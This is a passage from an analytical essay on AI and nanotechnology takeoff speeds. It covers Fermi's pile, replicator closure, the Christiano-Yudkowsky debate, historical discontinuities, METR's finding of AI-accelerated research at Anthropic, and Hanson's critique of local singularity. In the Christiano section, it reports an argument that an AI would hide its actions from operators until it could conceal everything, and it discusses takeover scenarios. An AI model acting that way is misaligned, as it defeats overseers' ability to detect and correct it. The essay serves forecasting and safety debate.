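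The usual model for such a day is 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky (2008) retold the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* to show how steady changes can have an abrupt result. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

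With layer 57 in place, the team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final pull, of twelve inches, *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for a 16,000-fold increase.

When *k* is below 1, a stray neutron starts a chain of splittings that eventually dies out. The chain's average length is 1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). That is 100 splittings when *k* is 0.99 and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit. Raising *k* by only about a tenth of a percent, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, is therefore enough to keep the reaction in a pile from settling down.

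With *k* at 1.0006, the radiation takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double, so each generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second. This is slow for neutrons, and it happens because a few of them emerge late. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the reaction would have run away if *k* had gone about 0.65 percent above 1. Fermi knew this and kept *k* well below that level.

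The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, more than two and a half years after the afternoon when the pile went critical.

### Ninety-nine percent of a replicator

For self-copying machines, the counterpart of *k* is closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from a 2015 space conference, defines a factory as fully closed if it makes all its components and all the tools needed to make them. It must also meet its own needs for energy and information as well as matter. The tools make full closure especially demanding because they have components too.

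Engineers have worked on large-scale self-replicating machines. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited the group's report in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, and Freitas (1981) described a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada is now developing a lunar replicator that would start by making only some of its own parts. According to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*, it would make most of its metal parts, while Earth might at first supply the electronics, motors and sensors as "vitamins".

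In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used partial closure to argue against a single decisive day in nanotechnology. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". He imagined twenty-five countries in a race, sharing some results and keeping others secret. By the time one country has machines that build themselves from whatever is lying around, many others have machines that can do it from prepared feedstock. When the first country reached that earlier stage, others were already making some machines on assembly lines. In this scenario, no country suddenly gains replication while the rest have nothing. Yudkowsky thought it plausible but warned that any of its many details could be wrong.

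One reply is that the last part can matter more than all the others together. Suppose a group's machines double in number every day when they have everything they need, but each new machine requires one chip that the machines cannot make. The group starts with one machine, and its suppliers deliver 1,000 chips a day.

| Day | Machines, if the group buys the chips | Machines, if they can make the chips |
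|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | About 11,000 | About 1 million |
| 30 | About 21,000 | About 1.1 billion |

The missing chip makes no difference for the first ten days. After that, the first group can add only 1,000 machines a day, no matter how much it improves the other 99 percent of the machine.

Making more of the missing parts speeds growth, but outside supply still limits it until the machines reach full closure. If a tonne of imported parts arrives every day, machines that make 99 percent of their own weight can add 100 tonnes a day, and machines that make 99.9 percent can add 1,000. The formula is the same as for the pile, 1/(1 − *c*), with closure *c* in place of *k*.

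Now suppose the group buying chips is a rival of the other group and learns to make its own chips on day 30. It has 21,000 machines by then, so it is about 16 days behind, whereas a group starting from nothing would be 30 days behind. But it is still outnumbered 50,000 to 1 for as long as both groups keep doubling. In this example, having been close helps Yudkowsky's neighbouring countries, but not enough to prevent a monopoly.

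The example depends on chips being scarce. A rival with 100 million of them in a warehouse could have kept up for 26 days. How much a missing item limits the machines' growth depends on whether its supply can grow as fast as they do, and its share of their weight is a poor guide to that. Freitas and Merkle give a chemical formula for one of their assembler designs. It has about 204 million atoms, all carbon and hydrogen except for 30 of silicon and 30 of tin. The machine could not make a single copy without tin, but one gram, which anyone can buy, is enough for about 660 kilograms of assemblers. A part that only one slow factory can make is a much bigger obstacle, even if it weighs just as little.

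A gradual approach to full closure can still end in an abrupt change if the last missing part is hard to make and hard to stockpile. If that part is a common chemical, the change comes earlier, when the machines can do everything else. In both cases, the value of crossing the threshold first depends on the doubling time.

Yudkowsky also thought a gradual start would not make the later race safe. Today a laboratory that improves batteries by 50 percent has to wait for someone to build a factory. If every country had nanofactories, a defence minister might have five minutes before a rival's weapons all had the new battery. A long series of smaller breakthrough days would then replace the single great one.

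### Christiano's case for a gradual approach

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would arrive less abruptly than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the question at length in writing.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great. He supported this by appealing to profit. If it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. The final system would therefore arrive among strong competitors, and its owner would not go suddenly from having no power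 to having supremacy.

He also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" here means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff might well come sooner than an abrupt one.

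Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world. Similarly, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He thought the gap might be especially wide in strategy. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would still be caught if it did anything suspicious, so it would wait to act until it could hide everything.

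Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much more useful. But AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they would soon make such an easy improvement. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with chimpanzees, though it doesn't show that every useful ability can come in small amounts.

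Christiano thought that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the pile, which behaves very differently at a *k* of 0.999 than at 1.001. Both points held for the Chicago pile, which had been just short of critical an hour or so earlier. But neutrons took a tenth of a second per generation. If each round of AI improvement took three months, doubling anything at a *k* of 1.0006 would take almost 300 years. An AI would have to get well past the threshold, or complete each round much faster, before anyone saw an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related point that the most extreme forms of growth are possible only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

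A smooth curve can fail Christiano's test. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 1 to 2, and slightly more if human output grew too, so the four-year doubling just came first. But if AI output grew tenfold a year, the total would have risen by only an eighth in the four years before the first one-year doubling. That growth would fail the test, and most people would call it sudden, even though the curve is smooth.

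The comment raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Christiano also told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. That would create the kind of backlog Drexler expected from a delay in building assemblers. World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so the test is still unresolved.

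### How often technology has jumped

Both men appealed to history, and AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has tried to count the historical cases of sudden progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record came. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

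They counted a jump as substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it. They found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids in about a century |
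| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Ran at a loss for years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | Little military effect |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 | Crossings four times as fast as by ship |
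| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a span | Over 100 | An extremely busy road bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | Not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | Still higher temperatures within a year |

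About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps made up 14 percent of all the progress. But the researchers picked trends they expected to be jumpy, so these figures are more like upper limits. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four would have jumps of this kind. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on the accelerating curve that fits the naval data better.

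*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that some jumps came from gradual progress that nobody was counting yet. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of ocean liners if it could have crossed the Atlantic. It couldn't, so for 16 years aeroplanes got faster without affecting the transatlantic record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all of that speed counted at once. A replicator one part short of closure is in the same position. Anyone who had been following aeroplanes would have expected the jump, though, and several teams were preparing for the flight in 1919.

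Nuclear weapons are the historical case that best supports Drexler. Grace lists four features that may explain their jump: a new physical phenomenon, enormous investment, the late discovery that they were possible, and a mechanism with a threshold. Assemblers would have the threshold and perhaps the investment. But they rely on known physics, and people have discussed them since the 1980s, so rivals would have much more warning than anyone had in 1939.

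Neither of the two AI trends in the survey contains a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition, and that trend was very short. In a separate article, AI Impacts called the arguments that AI would be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### A jump in ability and a jump in effects

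Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a jump has happened. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but, because it was so good at attacking software, gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their own programs first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence.

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. By AI Impacts' standards, seven months is far too small a jump to count, but those standards suit trends that cover decades or centuries. This trend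 went back only to early 2025, so seven months is a large departure from it, but the trend is also not very well established.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a code library that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic model had made a marked jump in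 February.

Much of the disagreement about Mythos goes away once its abilities and their effects are measured separately. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI in general improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Zvi applied this distinction to Mythos in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thought its abilities were about what one would expect from its size and the time that had passed, but that they had crossed a threshold at which they became dangerous. Epoch AI similarly concluded that if such models were widely available, everyone would probably have to repair flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

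An AI's effects can jump while its ability rises smoothly, because many tasks succeed only when every step works. If a model gets each step of a ten-step attack right 70 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 89 percent per step, the success rate is about 31 percent. Something similar may have happened in one of the British institute's simulated network attacks, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

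The reverse also happens, as with the Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern*. Drexler's scenario requires a jump in effects, and one group must be well past the threshold before anyone else reaches it. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of progress. At the current growth rate of AI chip sales, a four-month lead corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

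## Machines that design machines: from automated engineering to hard takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that machines would take over the design of other machines and work about a million times faster than people. If so, a lead of a few months would matter far more, because the leading group could fit centuries of engineering into it. If the group's stored designs failed their first tests, it could correct them almost at once. This part of the 1986 argument comes closest to the later idea of a hard takeoff.

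### An engineer's year in ten seconds

Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with physical objects, from social AI, which deals with people. Automated engineering needs only technical AI, so a system could be a superb designer without being able to hold a conversation. His modest example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose fleet designs had won a national space war game tournament two years in a row.

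Drexler estimated how fast such systems might become by comparing them with the brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about a hundred metres a second, and signals in a wire are about a million times faster. He imagined a block the size of a coffee mug, structured like a brain but with parts built by assemblers. It would draw fifteen megawatts of electricity and need about three tons of water a minute for cooling. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

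The arithmetic is right. Eight hours a day for a year is 2,920 hours, or 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds. The device would do about 58,000 years of engineering in a week. The power figure also makes sense, since a brain runs on 15 to 20 watts and a million times that is 15 to 20 megawatts. Each engineer-year would take about 44 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American house uses in a day and a half.

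But the calculation treats engineering as pure thought. Engineers also wait for parts and test results, which don't arrive sooner when the engineers think faster.

### A short leap and then a plateau

Drexler expected AI to bring the assembler breakthrough sooner, by helping people design molecular machines, and to make the leap afterwards bigger, by helping them prepare designs for the assemblers to build. An earlier breakthrough leaves less time to build up a backlog of designs, but faster design can more than make up for that. If AI makes designers ten times as productive and halves the time before the breakthrough, the backlog is still five times as large.

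After the breakthrough, assemblers would build much faster computers, and engineering systems running on those computers would design better assemblers and computers. Drexler also remarked that AI systems able to build better ones would bring an explosion of capability, but he did not develop the point much. The book is about technology as a whole, and AI was one of several things that would speed it up.

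He thought the leap would be brief because physics limits what anyone can design. No material can be stronger than its chemical bonds allow, and no signal can travel faster than light. Very fast engineers would soon get close to those limits, and then technology would level off.

If progress reaches a plateau, a group that starts late can still reach the same level and end the leader's technical advantage. This gives the leader another reason to act early.

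### What multiplies

Machinery multiplies in the first step of Drexler's argument, whereas the ability to design multiplies in a hard takeoff. The two loops look alike because the product of each round does the work of the next, but they differ in almost every part.

| | Self-copying assemblers | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next round | A machine and its instructions | A better designer |
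| What each round improves | Only the number of machines | The speed or quality of the design work |
| What slows a round | Atoms, energy, waste heat | Hard problems, experiments, computer chips |
| Length of a round | Stays the same | Can shrink or grow |
| What ends the growth | Materials run out | Nobody can find a better design |

The length of each round makes the biggest difference. Replicators grow exponentially because their doubling time is fixed. With machines that design better machines, growth is faster than exponential if each better designer finishes the next improvement sooner, but it can be slower if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Replicators don't have this problem, because the thousandth copy is no harder to make than the first.

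Bacteria also prove that a self-copying machine can exist and can double in well under an hour, but there is no such natural proof that a mind can quickly design a better mind, which then does the same.

### Good and Vinge on the intelligence explosion

The second loop is older than Drexler's book. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He had been giving talks on the subject since October 1962 and finished a first draft in April 1963, according to his note in the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

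Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

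Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. But he did not say how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build. If each improvement were half as big as the one before, even an endless series of them would add up to only twice the first.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that progress will be much faster when intelligence greater than human drives it, and that it will probably include creating still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". The best analogy he saw was with evolution. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the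 world. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would, he argued, bring a comparably large change.

Vinge thought the runaway would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution, and that it might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He admitted he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

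Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-level mind running very fast, and a "strongly superhuman" one is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of experience. Drexler's coffee-mug engineer is superhuman only in the weak sense. Speed is enough for Drexler's purpose, because the leader needs to do a great deal of ordinary engineering quickly. A hard takeoff to vastly superhuman AI needs more than speed, although a fast engineer could use its extra centuries to work out how to build a better mind.

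Vinge also described how the runaway might not happen. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, some machines would be very powerful, but computers would stop getting faster.

### Yudkowsky's shrinking series

Yudkowsky put numbers on the shortening rounds. In November 1996, when he was 17, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, began from the rule that computers double in power every eighteen months. If computers did the research themselves, he argued, the doubling would take eighteen months of *their* time, and each doubling would make their time run twice as fast. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on:

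18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

Three years after computers match human researchers, therefore, computing power goes to infinity. He estimated that this would happen in about 2025.

In the same letter he called these arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. So he knew that such growth runs into limits, just as replicators run out of chemicals. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, credited Good and Vinge with the idea that intelligence could speed up its own improvement, and asked whether he had been the first to suggest that the result might actually be infinite.

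Drexler's plateau removes the infinity but hardly changes the timetable. Suppose the limit is a computer a million times faster than the first one, which is 20 doublings. The series reaches that limit about 90 seconds before the three years are up. It reaches a thousandfold speed-up, after ten doublings, about a day before the end. The rise from a thousandfold to a millionfold would therefore take about a day, with no change in the rule.

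The last steps of the series leave too little time for any chip factory to retool, so they require hardware that can be rebuilt very quickly. Nanotechnology was the obvious candidate. In the 1996 letter, Yudkowsky presented it as a way to improve minds. He wrote that there was no reason why people shouldn't think "millions of times faster", with sped-up neurons and some new ones, and he considered this a far more powerful use of nanotechnology than producing material abundance.

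Other members of the Extropians' e-mail list had doubts. *Re: Extropian Form Letter* objects that people had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s with almost no progress, and that uploading would require breakthroughs in many fields. The description of AI was fair in 1996 but is badly out of date now.

### Where the phrase "hard takeoff" came from

Yudkowsky was already writing of "takeoff time" in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He argued that improving human brains has two stages, because people must first invent a treatment and then wait for the improved people to invent the next one. He thought the treatments would take years and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. An AI that rewrites itself has only one stage, so he expected AI to reach superhuman intelligence first.

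The term "hard takeoff" was in use by 2001. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, quotes a list member called spike66, who remembered people discussing "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." at Extro-5, a 2001 Extropian conference. In the hardest version spike66 knew of, and attributed to Yudkowsky among others, an AI writes all the remaining software by itself in the last few minutes. The phrase already described software improvement that finishes before people can respond.

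"Singularity" was a less useful word for this because it had several meanings, only some of which concerned speed. In a 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), Yudkowsky traced the word from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and back to infinities.

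### Experiments and chips

The main objection to a hard takeoff is that some steps in the loop, such as testing ideas and making chips, do not speed up just because thinking does. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reframes the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself, and calls this an open problem. The 1996 series shows how much the outcome depends on those returns. In each row of this table, the first doubling takes eighteen months and growth stops after 20 doublings.

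| Assumption | All 20 doublings | The last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking speeds up everything | 3 years | 1 day |
| One month of each doubling cannot be shortened | 4½ years | 10 months |
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | 6 years | 4 months |
| Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last | 30 years | 15 years |

If just one of the original eighteen months can't be shortened, the final day stretches to ten months. In the last row, the work gets harder exactly as fast as the researchers speed up, so the pace never changes. A hard takeoff therefore requires nearly all of the loop to speed up, not just the thinking.

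Drexler argued that testing would not hold nanotechnology back for long, because assemblers could build a small test device very quickly and its parts would move so fast that the test would soon be over. At fifteen minutes a round, fifty rounds of correction would take half a day. This argument works well for devices of molecular size but less well for large ones, since a missile that flies for ten minutes takes ten minutes to test.

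It also makes the million-fold speed matter much less than it seems to. At that speed, Drexler's engineer could do 28 years of human thinking in fifteen minutes, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting. If the thinking in each round would take a person a 40-hour week, a machine a million times faster would finish the fifty rounds in about twelve and a half hours, and one a thousand times faster would finish in about fourteen and a half.

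In AI research, the experiments are training runs on computer chips. Assemblers could speed these up only once they were making better chips, so Drexler's answer does not apply to an AI limited to existing hardware. How far extra thinking can replace extra experiments is disputed. By Tadepalli's formula, a million times the labour on the same chips would speed up software progress about 2,000 times, which is a year's progress every four and a half hours. But the formula assumes that thinking can always make up for a missing experiment, and it is probably unreliable so far outside what researchers have observed. If some experiments are indispensable, the second row of the table is the better guide.

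### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the early part of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at one leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

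METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks, much like the scale Ho and colleagues built. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

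Other ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The benchmarks are also getting too easy to measure the best models well, and nobody is sure how closely scores on them reflect performance on less tidy work.

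METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Reasoning models are one possible factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But the first of these models came out in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their effect.

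Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. He argues that if AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that part of the speed-up should be attributed to that computing power. In his formula, tripling both labour and experimental computing triples progress, while tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. He puts AI's share below half. METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use of the chips. If Tadepalli is right, much of the speed-up depends on chips that the AI does not make.

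Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the main objection to a hard takeoff, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

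A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Better software is only one source of progress, and the other is bigger training runs. If slightly more than half of the normal pace comes from software, as Ho and colleagues estimated, doubling the total requires software to improve nearly three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
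2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to living ten days for each day that passes outside. Drexler imagined the same kind of advantage, but by a factor of a million. People are still involved in the work, however. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".

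Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

One doubling of the pace in about a year is consistent with both Yudkowsky's series and a much slower process. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next will come by about April 2027 and the series will reach its limit in October 2027. Cotra extrapolates to a similar date, with superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But if each doubling takes another year, it will be about 2034 before AI research makes as much progress in a day as it made in a year before the first doubling.

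## Independence from the world economy: whether one group can grow alone

Anthropic's researchers may get ten days' work done in one, but they use chips that other companies make, and customers and investors pay for the chips and the electricity. Such a company can grow only as fast as its suppliers allow. Drexler's leading force would hardly need suppliers, since its assemblers would turn common materials and sunlight into more assemblers. His argument depends on this, because a group that has to buy most of what it uses can't outgrow the rest of the world in a few days. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has made the fullest criticism of the idea.

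### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that futurists who expect enormous technological change, himself included, tend to share a bias. They expect far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He still thought so when he revised the essay in 2001.

Hanson began by arguing that the worldwide division of labour made people rich. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small groups that did much the same. Since then people have specialized, first within towns and later across the world. A product now typically comes from far away and contains parts from other distant places. Transport is expensive, but specialists who work near each other become so much better at their jobs that the gains are many times the expense.

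Human minds evolved in small tribes, and Hanson suggested that futurists still picture the future as a self-sufficient tribe. One of his examples was the space colony that imports almost nothing from Earth. He pointed out that a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, yet hardly anybody wants one. His other examples included factories that can make anything and AI programs with the general abilities of a person.

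The psychology may be right, but a belief that comes from bias can still be true. Hanson granted that self-sufficient systems are physically possible, but claimed that people would seldom choose to build them, because small groups that trade stay far more capable than those that don't. This argument is convincing for ordinary businesses but less so for a government that wants to arm quickly, which might accept a rather inefficient factory if no outsider could cut off its supplies.

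### What a free factory would be worth

Hanson also argued from costs. By his figures, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital used in it, such as machines and buildings, about 5 percent. He thought nanotechnology by itself would directly lower the cost of only that capital.

A simple calculation shows how little that would do for the whole economy. Suppose something that takes up a share *s* of all spending becomes free, and people go on using everything in the same proportions as before. The resources that used to go into it can then produce more of everything, and total output rises by a factor of

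1/(1 − *s*)

Free manufacturing capital would therefore raise output by 5.3 percent, and free manufacturing by 17.6 percent. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years, so the first gain equals about 13 months of ordinary growth and the second about three and a half years. The same formula applies to machines that import some of their parts, because in both cases the inputs that stay expensive limit the gains from the rest.

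This bound is somewhat too strict, because people use more of things that become cheap. If manufacturing capital kept its 5 percent share of spending while its price fell a thousandfold, output would rise by a factor of 1,000<sup>0.05</sup>, or about 41 percent. A millionfold fall would double output, but even that would be a one-time gain, equal to fifteen years of growth at the old rate.

But a group that is arming itself doesn't buy the average basket of goods. It can do without extra housing, medical care and haircuts. If manufacturing accounts for 90 percent of the cost of a missile, free manufacturing lets the same budget buy ten times as many. Hanson's figures are good evidence that assemblers alone wouldn't make a country suddenly rich in everything, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't make it suddenly dangerous.

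Hanson's point about automation is harder to answer. He used the term "genie" for a factory that can make any product from a design. Such a factory would have to build and run a production line for each new product, including checking quality, handling waste and recovering from errors, without people and inside one device. Hanson thought this would require AI far beyond anything that existed at the time, so control over individual atoms would be far from enough. The objection gets weaker as AI improves, because a group with very capable AI could build such a factory more easily than a group with only assemblers.

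### Local singularity

Hanson thought it was reasonable to imagine economic growth becoming much faster, because it had accelerated before. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every two hundred thousand years before farming, and every thousand years between farming and the industrial revolution. But he doubted that one small part of the economy could accelerate by itself. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions had little contact with each other, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

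Hanson used the term "local singularity" for the opposite scenario, in which a company or small country makes a sudden advance that helps it make further advances, until it is strong enough to take over everything. The advance might be in nanotechnology, AI or space colonization. Hanson saw these as versions of one story because each assumes a technology that is both autonomous and very powerful. It is autonomous if progress depends only on earlier progress in the same field, which a small group can keep producing at will, and very powerful if that progress alone is enough to take over the world. Hanson knew of no technology that had ever met both conditions.

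The two takeovers fall short in different ways. A self-copying assembler could multiply without outside help but wouldn't design anything, while an AI could design its own successor but can't by itself make the chips that successor would run on. Each could supply what the other lacks, so a group with both would come much closer to Hanson's description than a group with only one.

### A factory that makes its own supplies

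In November 2008, on the blog he shared with Yudkowsky, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that are good for improving each other and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to this in real life. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

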